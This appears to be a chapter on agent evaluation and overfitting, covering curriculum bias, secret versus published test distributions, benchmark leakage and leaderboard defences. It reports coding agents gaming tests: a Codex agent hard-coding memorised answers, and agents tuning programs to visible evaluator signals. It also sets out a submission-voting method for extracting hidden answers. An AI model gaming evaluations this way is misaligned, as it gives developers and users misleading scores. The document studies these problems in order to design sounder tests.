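*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) identifies a fault in this approach. Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors and can't see which one hides the prize. In the target, the prize is behind the left door in 70% of episodes, but the curriculum puts it there in only 30%. The agent learns to open the right door because that wins 70% of training episodes. It then wins 30% of target episodes, but would have won 70% by always opening the left door.

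The curriculum has changed how often the agent meets each situation, and the agent has learned those frequencies. This does no harm if the agent can see the prize, because it will go to the correct door however often each one comes up. A clue also prevents the harm if it is reliable enough to outweigh the bias, which at these frequencies means indicating the correct door more than 70% of the time. If a sound comes from the correct door 80% of the time, following it is the best strategy in both training and the target. If it comes from the correct door only 60% of the time, the agent learns from the curriculum to ignore it and always choose the right-hand door.

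The simplest correction is to stop the curriculum from controlling the hidden fact. The curriculum can still set how many rooms the agent must cross before reaching the doors, but the simulator places the prize on the left 70% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. They tested it in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of episodes and was worth 3 points, while the banana was correct in 30% and was worth 10. Always choosing the banana was therefore best, averaging 3 points against 2.1 for the apple. The ordinary curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worse than agents trained on random draws. With grounding, the agents learned to cross more complicated layouts and to choose the banana.

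Naive grounding, which draws the hidden fact at its true frequency, is less useful when that fact affects the whole episode. For example, a driving agent needs practice on invisible black ice, but ice is rare in the target distribution, so naive grounding provides little of it. If the curriculum adds more ice, the agent may learn to drive slowly in good weather.

Jiang and colleagues' full method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then redraws the ice from the target distribution, taking account of what the agent has experienced so far. The agent learns from what its action leads to in this second simulator. In symbols, it maximises

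E_{h~D}[U(A | h)]

where h is what has happened so far in an episode, D is the distribution of such histories that the curriculum produces, and U is the score that the agent could expect from then on in the target. The agent can therefore practise many rare situations while still judging its decisions by the target's frequencies.

The researchers tested the trained agents on simulated Formula 1 tracks. In the target, ice covered about 6% of a track on average.

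| Ice in the test | Random draws | Ordinary curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of track | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of track | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding on the target distribution and much better on very icy tracks. The ordinary curriculum showed agents less ice than random draws did, probably because an agent can lose more points by driving badly on a clear track than on an icy one, where no agent can do well. Developers therefore can't assume that a curriculum's bias will be toward difficult conditions.

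SAMPLR requires the target's frequencies for the hidden facts and a simulator that can return to any exact state. It removes the bias that the curriculum adds, but not errors in the developer's estimate of those frequencies. If the developer wrongly believes that the prize is on the left in 30% of target episodes, SAMPLR will train the agent to open the door on the right.

### Training for the worst case

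A developer who has no reliable frequencies may still be able to list a set 𝒰 of plausible targets. Worst-case training looks for the agent whose lowest average score over that set is as high as possible:

max_A min_{T∈𝒰} E_{θ~T}[J(A, θ)]

If strong wind might blow anywhere from 5% to 45% of the time, the tuned controller's worst average is 61.25 and the cautious one's is 80.5, so the engineers should choose the cautious one. If they can narrow the range to between 5% and 15%, the worst averages are 83.75 for the tuned controller and 83.5 for the cautious one, which slightly favors the tuned one. The choice therefore still depends on knowledge of the target, because someone has to decide which range is plausible.

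A worst-case objective can also become useless if the set of plausible targets includes one on which every controller fails. Every controller scores zero in a hurricane, so if one plausible target consists entirely of hurricanes, all controllers have the same worst case. Minimising the largest regret avoids this, because every controller's regret in a hurricane is zero.

EPOpt, a softer version of worst-case training, draws environments at random but learns only from the lowest-scoring episodes. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared a version that learned from the worst 10 episodes in every 100 with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, and with RL², which is designed to help agents adapt to each environment as they go.

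The experiments used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had a fixed version, a varied version with properties such as mass and length drawn from a range, and an extreme version with those properties drawn from outside that range. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which agents reached the goal, averaged over the six tasks. "Similar" means training and testing on the varied version, and "different" combines three tests in which the agents met conditions outside their training.

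| Method | Fixed version | Similar conditions | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better overall than the two specialised methods, and that training on varied environments was fairly effective. But EPOpt with PPO had the best score when test conditions were similar to those in training, and it beat ordinary PPO when they were different. EPOpt helped on the three tasks where the agent chooses how much force to apply, but hurt on the three where it picks from a short list of actions.

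The specialised methods often failed to learn even the fixed version, so their low scores reflect how hard they were to train more than whether their objectives were right. RL² used a kind of network with memory that also made ordinary PPO perform badly. In two of the three tests behind the last column, agents trained only on the fixed version, so EPOpt had no varied environments to train on. The results are a good reason to try ordinary training on varied environments first, but they are weak evidence against worst-case training itself.

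### Language-model agents and unfamiliar environments

Developers of language-model agents often can't list the plausible targets, because customers connect agents to software the developers have never seen. The developers can still choose which environments to train in. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in one text environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, AlfWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

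The table gives success rates for a version of the model that was first trained on examples. The second column gives the average length of the text describing each situation, and the third gives the average number of steps per task, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Characters | Steps | AlfWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
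| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| AlfWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Training lowered the score in every unfamiliar environment, whereas Xi and colleagues had found small average gains with other models. SciWorld and Sokoban were the best training environments here because they lowered scores elsewhere the least. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information the agent has to read at each step and the long plans the tasks need. This explanation is plausible but not established, since there were only four environments, and the researchers themselves call the evidence indicative.

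Realism didn't explain the differences. AlfWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks far more than Sokoban does, yet the agent trained in AlfWorld did worst in SciWorld. This may be partly because it had learned more in its own environment, where it gained 61 points to the Sokoban agent's 36. When the researchers trained the Sokoban agent until it had gained more than the AlfWorld agent, its SciWorld score fell to 9.7, about the same as the AlfWorld agent's. Resemblance to the target therefore gave no advantage, but there is only weak evidence that Sokoban is better preparation for SciWorld.

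The researchers then tried a light form of randomisation. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the description of the situation. Across two starting versions of the model, scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons and fell in 3. A model trained in WebShop, for example, scored 25.8% in AlfWorld when its training included the added details and 17.0% when it did not. Scores in the training environment changed by at most 4 points. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that richer information causes better transfer, but the details may have helped by making it harder for the model to rely on exact wording. Too much irrelevant text made the tasks too hard to learn, so this kind of randomisation can also be too broad.

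Supervised warm-up, learning from example solutions before reinforcement learning, helped preserve performance in the environments that the examples covered. The examples included WebShop but not Sokoban. After training in Sokoban, the model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After training in WebShop, its Sokoban score rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without the warm-up, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A warm-up therefore helps only as far as the developer has guessed the target correctly and chosen examples that match it.

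Step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out its thoughts before acting, had the largest effect. The agent trained in AlfWorld scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% when the researchers disabled it. Reasoning usually helped in environments the agent had not trained in, with a few exceptions, mostly in tests on Sokoban. But it could lower scores in the training environment. The agent trained in Sokoban solved about 75% of Sokoban puzzles without reasoning and 50% with it, so a developer who looked only at Sokoban would have turned reasoning off. That would have lowered the agent's scores from 20.0% to 9.2% in AlfWorld, from 34.0% to 25.8% in WebShop and from 13.0% to 7.8% in SciWorld.

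## Whether to publish the test distribution or keep it secret

Developers prepare for the test they expect, so how much an evaluator tells them about it influences what they build. Evaluators, like developers, often know the target distribution only roughly. Publishing a test distribution that is slightly wrong will lead developers to fit their agents to the error, but keeping it secret prevents anyone outside from finding the error.

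### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues proposed three ways to run a test. All three use a generalized environment G, which is a set of environments with a probability for each.

In the *open* method, designers know G:

1. The evaluator writes down which environments count and how likely each one is, and publishes this.
2. Designers draw as many environments from G as they like and practise on them without limit.
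3. Each designer submits an agent.
4. The evaluator draws a new environment from G for every trial and combines the agent's scores.

Since the next environment is always unknown, it helps to specialise in G as a whole but not in any single environment. If G is only a guess at the target, specialising in it is uncertainty overfitting.

In the *secret* method, the evaluator hides G, gives designers a fixed set of environments from it for tuning, and tests the agent on other environments from G. A designer who has seen ten winds can't be sure what else might come up, so they have a reason to build an agent that copes with more than those ten.

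The evaluator doesn't have to write G down. An engineer could record the wind on forty randomly chosen days, give twenty of the recordings to designers and keep the rest for the test. People do much the same in supervised learning when they split labelled examples without describing where the examples came from.

A secret test distribution requires a neutral third party to run the tests, and it has to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to compare scores. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a competition, where all the agents are tested at about the same time, but probably not for comparing agents over several years.

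The *meta-generalized* method puts the evaluator's own doubt about the target into the test. The evaluator lists several plausible versions of G and gives each a probability:

H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩

where Γ is the set of versions and τ the probability distribution over them. For the helicopter, Γ might contain a sheltered valley, an open plain and a coast. The evaluator publishes H, and designers practise on as many versions as they like. The test consists of *meta-trials*. At the start of each one, the evaluator draws one version of G and keeps it fixed while the agent faces a series of environments from it. An agent that suits only the valley will do badly whenever the evaluator draws the coast.

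| Method | Data overfitting | Environment overfitting | Uncertainty overfitting | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public environment | Prevents it, if every trial uses fresh data | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | A simulator |
| Open | Prevents it | Prevents it | Does not prevent it | A written distribution |
| Secret | Prevents it | Gives good protection | Gives good protection while the secret lasts | Sample environments, a trusted third party and lasting secrecy |
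| Meta-generalized | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if the listed versions cover the target | A written distribution over distributions, and a great many trials |

The meta-generalized method looks best in the table because it needs no secrecy, but Whiteson and colleagues warned that it could require too many trials to be practical. It also doesn't protect an evaluator who has left the true target off the list, and designers can fit their agents to H just as they can fit them to a published G.

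### A worked example with wind

Suppose there are two helicopter controllers. Controller S always succeeds in winds of up to 5 metres per second, but only 20% of the time in stronger winds. Controller R succeeds 90% of the time in any wind. The published test only includes winds of up to 5 metres per second, but 30% of the winds at the real site are stronger.

| Controller | Published test | Target |
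|---|---|---|
| S | 1.00 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A self-interested designer who has read the specification will submit S, which wins the test but fails on almost a quarter of real flights.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the range of winds secret. The designer knows the weather at the site and thinks that the test matches it with probability q, and otherwise stops at 5 metres per second. R will score 0.90 either way. The expected score of S is

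(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.76 = 1 − 0.24q

This is below 0.90 when q is greater than 0.10/0.24, or about 42%. So secrecy leads the designer to build R only if the designer thinks the evaluator is fairly likely to have got the winds right. A designer who puts that chance at 20% expects 0.95 from S and will submit S despite the secrecy.

The threshold also depends on what the designer wants. Suppose only first place counts and the designer's only rival has entered whichever controller the designer doesn't choose. Then S wins, however narrowly, if the test stops at 5 metres per second, and R wins if it doesn't, so the designer should choose R only if q is above 50%.

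The environments that the evaluator releases for tuning can reveal the secret test distribution. If the hidden test only includes winds up to 5 metres per second, every practice wind drawn from it will be that light too. If the test matched the site, eight practice winds in a row would all be that light only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). A designer who began 90% sure that the test matched the site would be only 34% sure after seeing eight light winds, and would switch to S. The evaluator could release fewer winds, but designers would then have less to practise on.

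Keeping a test secret doesn't make it representative. Suppose the hidden test only includes winds up to 5 metres per second, and one team submits S while another submits R. The evaluator will report 1.0 for S and 0.9 for R, just as if the range had been public, and a buyer who trusts the ranking will choose the wrong controller. Secrecy can only affect which controllers the teams submit. To rank S and R correctly, the evaluator has to include strong winds in the test.

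The meta-generalized method lets the evaluator include them without being certain of them. Suppose H contains two equally likely versions, one that has winds only up to 5 metres per second and a windier one that matches the site. S averages 0.88 and R averages 0.90, so R wins narrowly. If the evaluator gave the windier version a probability of only 30%, S would win with 0.93, so the result still depends on the choice of τ.

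An agent can also learn during a meta-trial which version it is in. Suppose each meta-trial has 20 flights, and a third controller finds out how strong the wind was only after each landing. It flies like R for the first eight flights, then changes to S if none of them had strong wind. It averages 0.96 in the calm version and just under 0.90 in the windy version, where it changes to S by mistake about 6% of the time. Its overall average is 0.93, better than S or R alone. If the evaluator merged the two versions into a single distribution with a 15% chance of strong wind on each flight, the controller could learn nothing about the ninth flight from eight calm ones.

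### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues tried generalized testing on *tile coding*. A tile-coding agent divides the range of each quantity it observes, such as a car's position or speed, into cells and learns how good it is to be in each cell. The designer has to supply the range. If it is much too wide, most cells cover values that never occur, and the agent can't distinguish finely among the values that do.

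The researchers wrote an adaptive version that starts with the range of values it has observed so far. When a value falls outside that range, it transfers what it has learned to a larger one. In a single known environment, adapting is pointless because a designer can find the right range by experiment and set it by hand.

They therefore compared three families of agents in environments whose ranges varied a great deal:

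- The adaptive agents had no information about the range.
- The baseline agents used one fixed range, wide enough for every environment in the experiment.
- The "cheater" agents received the exact range for each environment.

The environments were variants of three standard tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. The researchers added random noise to the effects of actions and rescaled, shifted, inverted and distorted the agent's observations. They started episodes from either a fixed or a random position.

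For each exercise, they ran 3,024 configurations of each family on the same 25 tuning environments, one trial per environment. The configurations covered every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of another learning setting, and 48 ways of laying out the cells. From each family, they kept the configuration with the highest average reward per completed episode and ran it once in each of 100 new environments. The adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline in all three exercises and roughly matched the cheaters.

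This shows that a generalized test can reveal an advantage that a test in one environment would miss. It is much weaker evidence that adaptive tile coding is a good method, which the researchers didn't claim. They called the set-up artificial because they had designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agents, not to represent any real uncertainty.

The experiment also doesn't test secrecy. The people who tuned the agents had designed G themselves, so this was close to the open method. There was no separate target that G might have misrepresented, so uncertainty overfitting could not have appeared. To test for it, the researchers would have had to give one group of designers G and another only a sample, then compare the resulting agents on a third distribution. They didn't run the meta-generalized method either.

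The researchers pooled the three exercises into one set and compared adaptive configurations on it. The configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse than another one when they counted which of the two did better in each environment. Rewards in the three exercises have different ranges, so an average gives the most weight to the exercise with the largest numbers. Evaluators who publish a test need to choose its scoring formula as carefully as its environments, because designers will fit their agents to both.

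### When a public specification is safer

The main advantage of a public specification is that other people can correct it. In the wind example, anyone with the site's weather records could have told the organisers that 30% of winds exceed 5 metres per second. If the organisers had then extended the range to match, S would have scored 0.76 and R 0.90, so even a completely self-interested designer would have submitted R. This correction works whatever designers believe about the test, whereas hiding the distribution works only if they believe the test is probably right.

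Evaluators should welcome agents customised to a correct specification, because this is fitting rather than overfitting. In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues suggested enlarging the set of environments if agents approached the highest possible score.

They also doubted that anyone could control what designers know. Researchers who work with a benchmark for years learn what its environments are like, even if no one tells them. A test that relies on their ignorance will therefore gradually stop protecting against overfitting, and the evaluator may not notice. Assuming from the start that designers know everything about the distribution avoids this problem.

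Publishing the test distribution makes most sense when the evaluator can get the target distribution from good records or can choose it, as a company does when it decides which conditions its helicopters will fly in. Keeping the test distribution secret is more useful when the evaluator is guessing at the target and nobody else could guess much better.

For benchmarks made of written tasks, the evaluator can often publish the distribution and hide the tasks. A simulator can generate new winds indefinitely, so hiding particular ones gains nothing, but a software company with 500 past requests can't easily produce more. An agent that has memorised those 500 will get a misleading score. The company could publish the share of each kind of request (half are vague, for example), the tools, the time limits and the grading rules, and keep the requests themselves secret. Developers could then legitimately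 concentrate on vague requests, but couldn't prepare for a specific one, such as a complaint about the export page.

Publishing a test set lets people check it for faults, though somebody still has to do so. The problems in SWE-bench Verified have been public since August 2024, but OpenAI did not publish its review of the faulty ones until 2026.

### Visible and hidden test cases

Coding agents can also act as designers, and two research groups have compared what the agents build when they can and can't see the test.

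*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which an agent writes a program to remove noise from a signal. The official evaluator scores each program on five fixed signals. In the visible condition, the agents could read the evaluator's source code, including the scoring rule and how it generates the five signals. In the hidden condition, the researchers blocked access to the code and gave the agents only a description of the task and a score for each program they submitted.

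They tested a system called CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and their own system, EvoTrias, running each three times in each condition. They then scored the final programs on 25 new signals of the same five kinds and on 20 "shifted" signals, which included five further kinds, other types of noise and different settings. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| System | Evaluator code | Original signals | New signals of the same kinds | Shifted signals |
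|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Seeing the code raised the score on the original signals by 0.093 on average, but by only about 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds and 0.009 on shifted ones. An evaluator who looked only at the original signals would have concluded that seeing the code led to much better programs.

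One program from the visible condition shows how this happened. It guesses which of the five kinds of signal it has received and applies a procedure tuned for that kind. According to a comment in the code, the agent tuned these procedures to the evaluator's fixed signals. The program also has a branch for signals shorter than 500 points, with a note that the evaluator never uses signals that short. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones.

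The average of 0.009 combines effects in opposite directions. Visible code raised the score on shifted signals by 0.066 with a single CORAL agent, but lowered it by 0.020 with the other two systems. The improvement probably occurred because the code reveals the scoring rule as well as the test signals, and understanding the rule can help an agent write a better program for any signal. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the rule from the effect of seeing the signals, because the agents saw both or neither.

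The losses of 0.020 are too small to show that visible code does harm, since EvoTrias scored 0.733 on the original signals here but averaged 0.760 over three runs elsewhere in the paper, with what appear to be the same settings. The researchers also told the agents in the visible condition to look at the code, and designed the shifted signals to break the patterns that the original five share. Because they were promoting a system that hides its evaluator, an independent replication would be useful. The evidence that most of the advantage was lost is more convincing, because all three systems dropped by about 0.08 from the original signals to the shifted ones when the code was visible, and by at most 0.025 when it was hidden.

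On a different task, packing 26 circles into a square, making the code visible changed the score by less than 1%. This task asks only for that one arrangement, so the test case is the whole target, and an agent that specialises in it is doing what the researchers asked.

### Memorised answers in an unattended loop

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) left two coding agents to improve a program unsupervised for up to an hour or 30 attempts. The program receives a rough, computer-generated transcript of a recording. It has to identify which Quran verses the person recited and divide the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, and each had three runs.

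In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings used to score them, and a report on each failure included the correct verse numbers. The score measured error. An empty program scored 2.0, while Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex averaged 0.007.

Much of the difference came from memorised answers. The final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program included a rule that recognised a single garbled transcript and returned its answer. The researchers counted every six-digit number in the code, including any with a legitimate use, so the number of memorised answers may be somewhat lower.

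They then changed four things at once for a second study:

- The agents worked on 151 recordings, and the researchers scored the final programs on 107 others.
- The failure reports no longer contained the correct answers.
- The researchers told both agents that a hidden set existed and that memorising would not help.
- Each run took place in a fresh copy of the project with no access to other runs.

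The memorised verse numbers disappeared from Codex's programs, but nobody can tell from this study which change was responsible. Askarbekuly and colleagues admit this when they discuss the results, yet in their conclusion they credit "one paragraph of disclosure". The evidence doesn't support that, because removing the answers from the failure reports might have been enough on its own. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study and change one safeguard at a time.

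The hidden recordings also corrected the researchers' expectation, formed after the first study, that Codex's programs would do poorly on new recordings. On recognising and dividing verses, Codex had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Its overall average was worse, at 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5 to the program's error. An agent that exploits a visible test may therefore still be the better programmer, and the visible score isn't enough to tell whether it is.

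Both experiments are about hiding test cases, which is narrower than hiding a distribution. The 107 hidden recordings came from the same messaging service as the other 151, so a program could do well on all 258 and still fail for a different group of users who recite in another style or use worse microphones. Only the shifted signals in the noise-removal experiment partly tested for this.

### The Reinforcement Learning Competitions

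The organisers of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition kept the test distribution secret. The competition ran from November 2007 to July 2008 and covered six problems, including hovering a helicopter and playing Tetris. According to *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010), the organisers redesigned the evaluation to systematically encourage robust learning methods, which earlier competitions had not done.

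Contestants received training environments but not the distribution they were drawn from. For the helicopter, the organisers released 10 winds for practice and tested each agent on 15 others, with 1,000 episodes in each.

The organisers also kept the leaderboard separate from the final test. During the competition, teams could do "proving" runs in hidden environments and see how they ranked. The organisers then used different environments for the final result. In Tetris there were 10 environments for each purpose. A team that had adjusted its agent to climb the leaderboard therefore still faced new environments in the final, although these came from the same designers and probably resembled the earlier ones.

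After the event, in July 2008, Tanner announced in *First Dump of the Secret Code* (2008) that the organisers were releasing the hidden environments, the parameter values and the scripts that had generated them. Anyone could then check the test, which is how outsiders know that the helicopter's winds went no higher than 5 metres per second along each axis. The release also meant that the organisers couldn't use the same test in secret again.

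For 2009 they varied the wind in a more complicated way. Methods that first learned a model of how the helicopter flies excelled on the 2008 winds in a later analysis, but they were unreliable on the 2009 winds. One team combined a learned model with a simpler approach to reduce the risk of a crash. Its agent did best in 19 of 20 test runs but crashed in the other, so the team finished second.

### ARC-AGI's public, semi-private and private sets

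Developers of commercial AI models release new versions all year, so a competition with one final test doesn't suit them. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, therefore keeps several sets of tasks with different degrees of secrecy for its ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small interactive games.

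| Set | Who can see the tasks | What ARC Prize uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests through their online services | The leaderboard for commercial models |
| Private | A very small number of trusted parties | The final ranking in its competition |

A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so ARC Prize can't test it without sending the developer the tasks. ARC Prize requires companies not to retain these tasks, but acknowledges that a limited amount may leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private". *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* describes the separate private set as "theoretically free from leakage". In the second version of the benchmark, each of these two hidden sets has 120 tasks.

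ARC Prize hides its test tasks but publishes much of the rest, including example tasks, its testing software and its rules. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, which limits how long each set of tasks has to stay secret. This is close to publishing a description of the test while hiding its contents, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that its puzzles represent the work people do. It aims to measure how well a system copes with tasks it hasn't prepared for, and a public test can't measure that for long.

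ARC Prize checks its hidden tasks by giving them to people. At least two people have solved each task in the hidden sets of the second version. ARC Prize also used tests with over 400 people and results from existing AI systems to match the difficulty of the sets. It expects scores on them to differ by less than 1 percentage point if nobody has overfitted. Outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize's account of these checks, but a task with an impossible or misprinted answer would probably have failed them.

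The organisation also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. It expects overfitting to appear first on the public tasks, because developers can practise on them, and it treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This reasoning is harder to apply to the third version, because its public tasks are harder than its semi-private ones, so models should score higher on the semi-private set from the start. Overfitting to the public tasks would then also narrow the gap, even if nothing had leaked.

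### FrontierMath's ownership and errors

A test can be secret from the public but not from a company whose models it ranks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned the original problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions for most of them, but Epoch withholds the solutions to a smaller holdout set. OpenAI's ownership isn't evidence that it trained its models on the problems, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't. The secret method requires all competitors to be in the same position, and other developers don't have this access.

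Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI reported that an update had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch had published only a handful of the problems, so few outsiders could have looked for mistakes in the rest. ARC Prize can ask the public to try its hidden puzzles, but only a few mathematicians can check problems as hard as FrontierMath's. An evaluator who keeps such a test secret therefore has to pay independent experts to check it in confidence, preferably before publishing any scores.

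## How developers and agents learn a hidden test set

A test set can stop being secret even if the evaluator never publishes it. Developers can work out the answers from the scores they get back, training data can include a copy of the test, and agents can look up the answers while taking it. All of these raise the benchmark score without making the agent better at tasks in the target distribution, but they require different safeguards.

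### Learning the answers from scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, and anyone can submit a list of answers and learn what percentage are right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can still do well:

1. They submit 400 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.
2. They reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so a list that scored 49% now scores 51%.
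3. They answer each question the way most of the 400 lists do.

After the reversals, the lists are right 51.3% of the time on average, so about 205 of the 400 lists have the right answer to a typical question, with a standard deviation of 10. The right answer wins the vote if more than 200 lists have it. This happens for about 69% of questions, which is the final list's score on the hidden test. On new questions, the same 400 sources of random answers would still get 50%.

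With k submissions and n hidden questions, the expected score is roughly

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 1,000 questions, 100 submissions are enough for 60% and 1,000 are enough for 79%. A larger test is harder to exploit. With 10,000 questions, 400 submissions would give only 56%.

Honest developers also learn a hidden test set by accident when they keep whichever changes raise the score. A limit of ten submissions per team slows this down, but someone can get around the limit by opening many accounts.

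The amount of detail in the feedback can matter more than the number of submissions. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a single submission reveals every answer if the evaluator marks each question right or wrong. If the evaluator returns only the exact total, someone who changes one answer at a time needs about 1,000 submissions to learn them all.

An evaluator can detect this kind of leakage by keeping a second hidden set from the same distribution and never reporting scores on it during development. If developers have been learning the first set, their agents will do worse on the second. The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition had such a set because it used different environments for the leaderboard and the final.

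### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Computer scientists have also designed ways of reporting scores that reveal less about the test set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that changes only when a submission beats the best reported score by more than a step size chosen by the evaluator, say 5 points. The leaderboard then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest 5 points.

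In the example, the leaderboard will most likely show 50% for the first random list. There is only about a one in four chance that at least one of the other 399 will score above 55%, so the leaderboard will usually stay at 50%. The attacker then can't tell which lists to reverse.

The Ladder works because it limits how much a developer can learn about the hidden set. With 5-point steps, the best score can rise at most 20 times, however many submissions a developer makes, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. Developers base later submissions on earlier replies, so limiting the possible sequences of replies also limits how many possible submissions must be scored accurately on the hidden set.

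Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step size, the reported best score is very likely to be close to the best true score among the submissions so far. The error is at most about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

times a constant. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very large increase in submissions adds little to the error. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. Taking the constant as 1, the expression gives 23 points for 400 submissions on 1,000 questions, and just under 6 points if there are 100,000 questions. Most agent benchmarks have hundreds of tasks, so the Ladder can make cheating harder for them, but its guarantee tells their users very little. It also gives developers no information about submissions that fall short of the best.

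Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) wanted to let people ask many more questions of the same hidden data. In *The reusable holdout*, they suggest that the evaluator keep one set hidden and give developers another set from the same distribution for training. When a developer asks for a score, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets:

- If they are close, the evaluator returns the training score, which the developer could already calculate.
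- If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden example has much effect on the replies. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. The procedure guarantees that all the replies are very likely to be close to the true values. This holds even if the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the two scores differ grows only roughly with the square of that size.

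Both guarantees assume that the hidden examples are drawn independently from the distribution the score is meant to describe. Software tasks often aren't independent, because many come from the same project. The guarantees also assume that developers learn about the hidden set only through these replies, so the guarantees don't apply if the training data contains a copy of the set. Even a perfect estimate of the score on the benchmark distribution doesn't show how far that distribution is from the target.

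### Repeated scoring inside a single test

Some benchmarks give an agent feedback while it works, so the agent itself can learn the hidden test. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, consists of 134 long tasks in areas such as science, software and games. The researchers want to measure how well agents learn from feedback, so they give them at least 12 hours per task and can't withhold feedback to keep the test hidden.

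During development, the researchers found that an agent could sometimes recover hidden answers from detailed error feedback. They also found a policy that returned 301.5 on the random seed used for the test but only about 12 on average. Testing on that seed alone would have overstated the policy's average performance by a factor of about 25.

They responded by separating the agent's work from the grading. The agent works in one container, an isolated computing environment that holds no hidden test material. It can submit work to a judge in another container. The judge runs the hidden tests and returns only the feedback specified for that task. A server between the two containers enforces waiting times between submissions. For some optimisation tasks, the agent can test its program locally, but the judge uses hidden seeds.

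With a half-hour wait between submissions, for example, an agent could make about 24 submissions in 12 hours. If those were random submissions on the 1,000-question test, the voting trick would give 55% instead of 69%. But waiting times would hardly help if each reply revealed individual answers.

The researchers also score the agent's work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the results, to track progress between submissions. These scores can't detect overfitting to the judge, because the same judge produces them. *EdgeBench* plots the best score so far over time, so its curve can never go down. If agents learn quirks of the judge, or if scores vary by chance, the curve will rise faster than the agents' real ability. Scoring the final work on a fresh set of hidden cases would show by how much.

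### Test questions in training data

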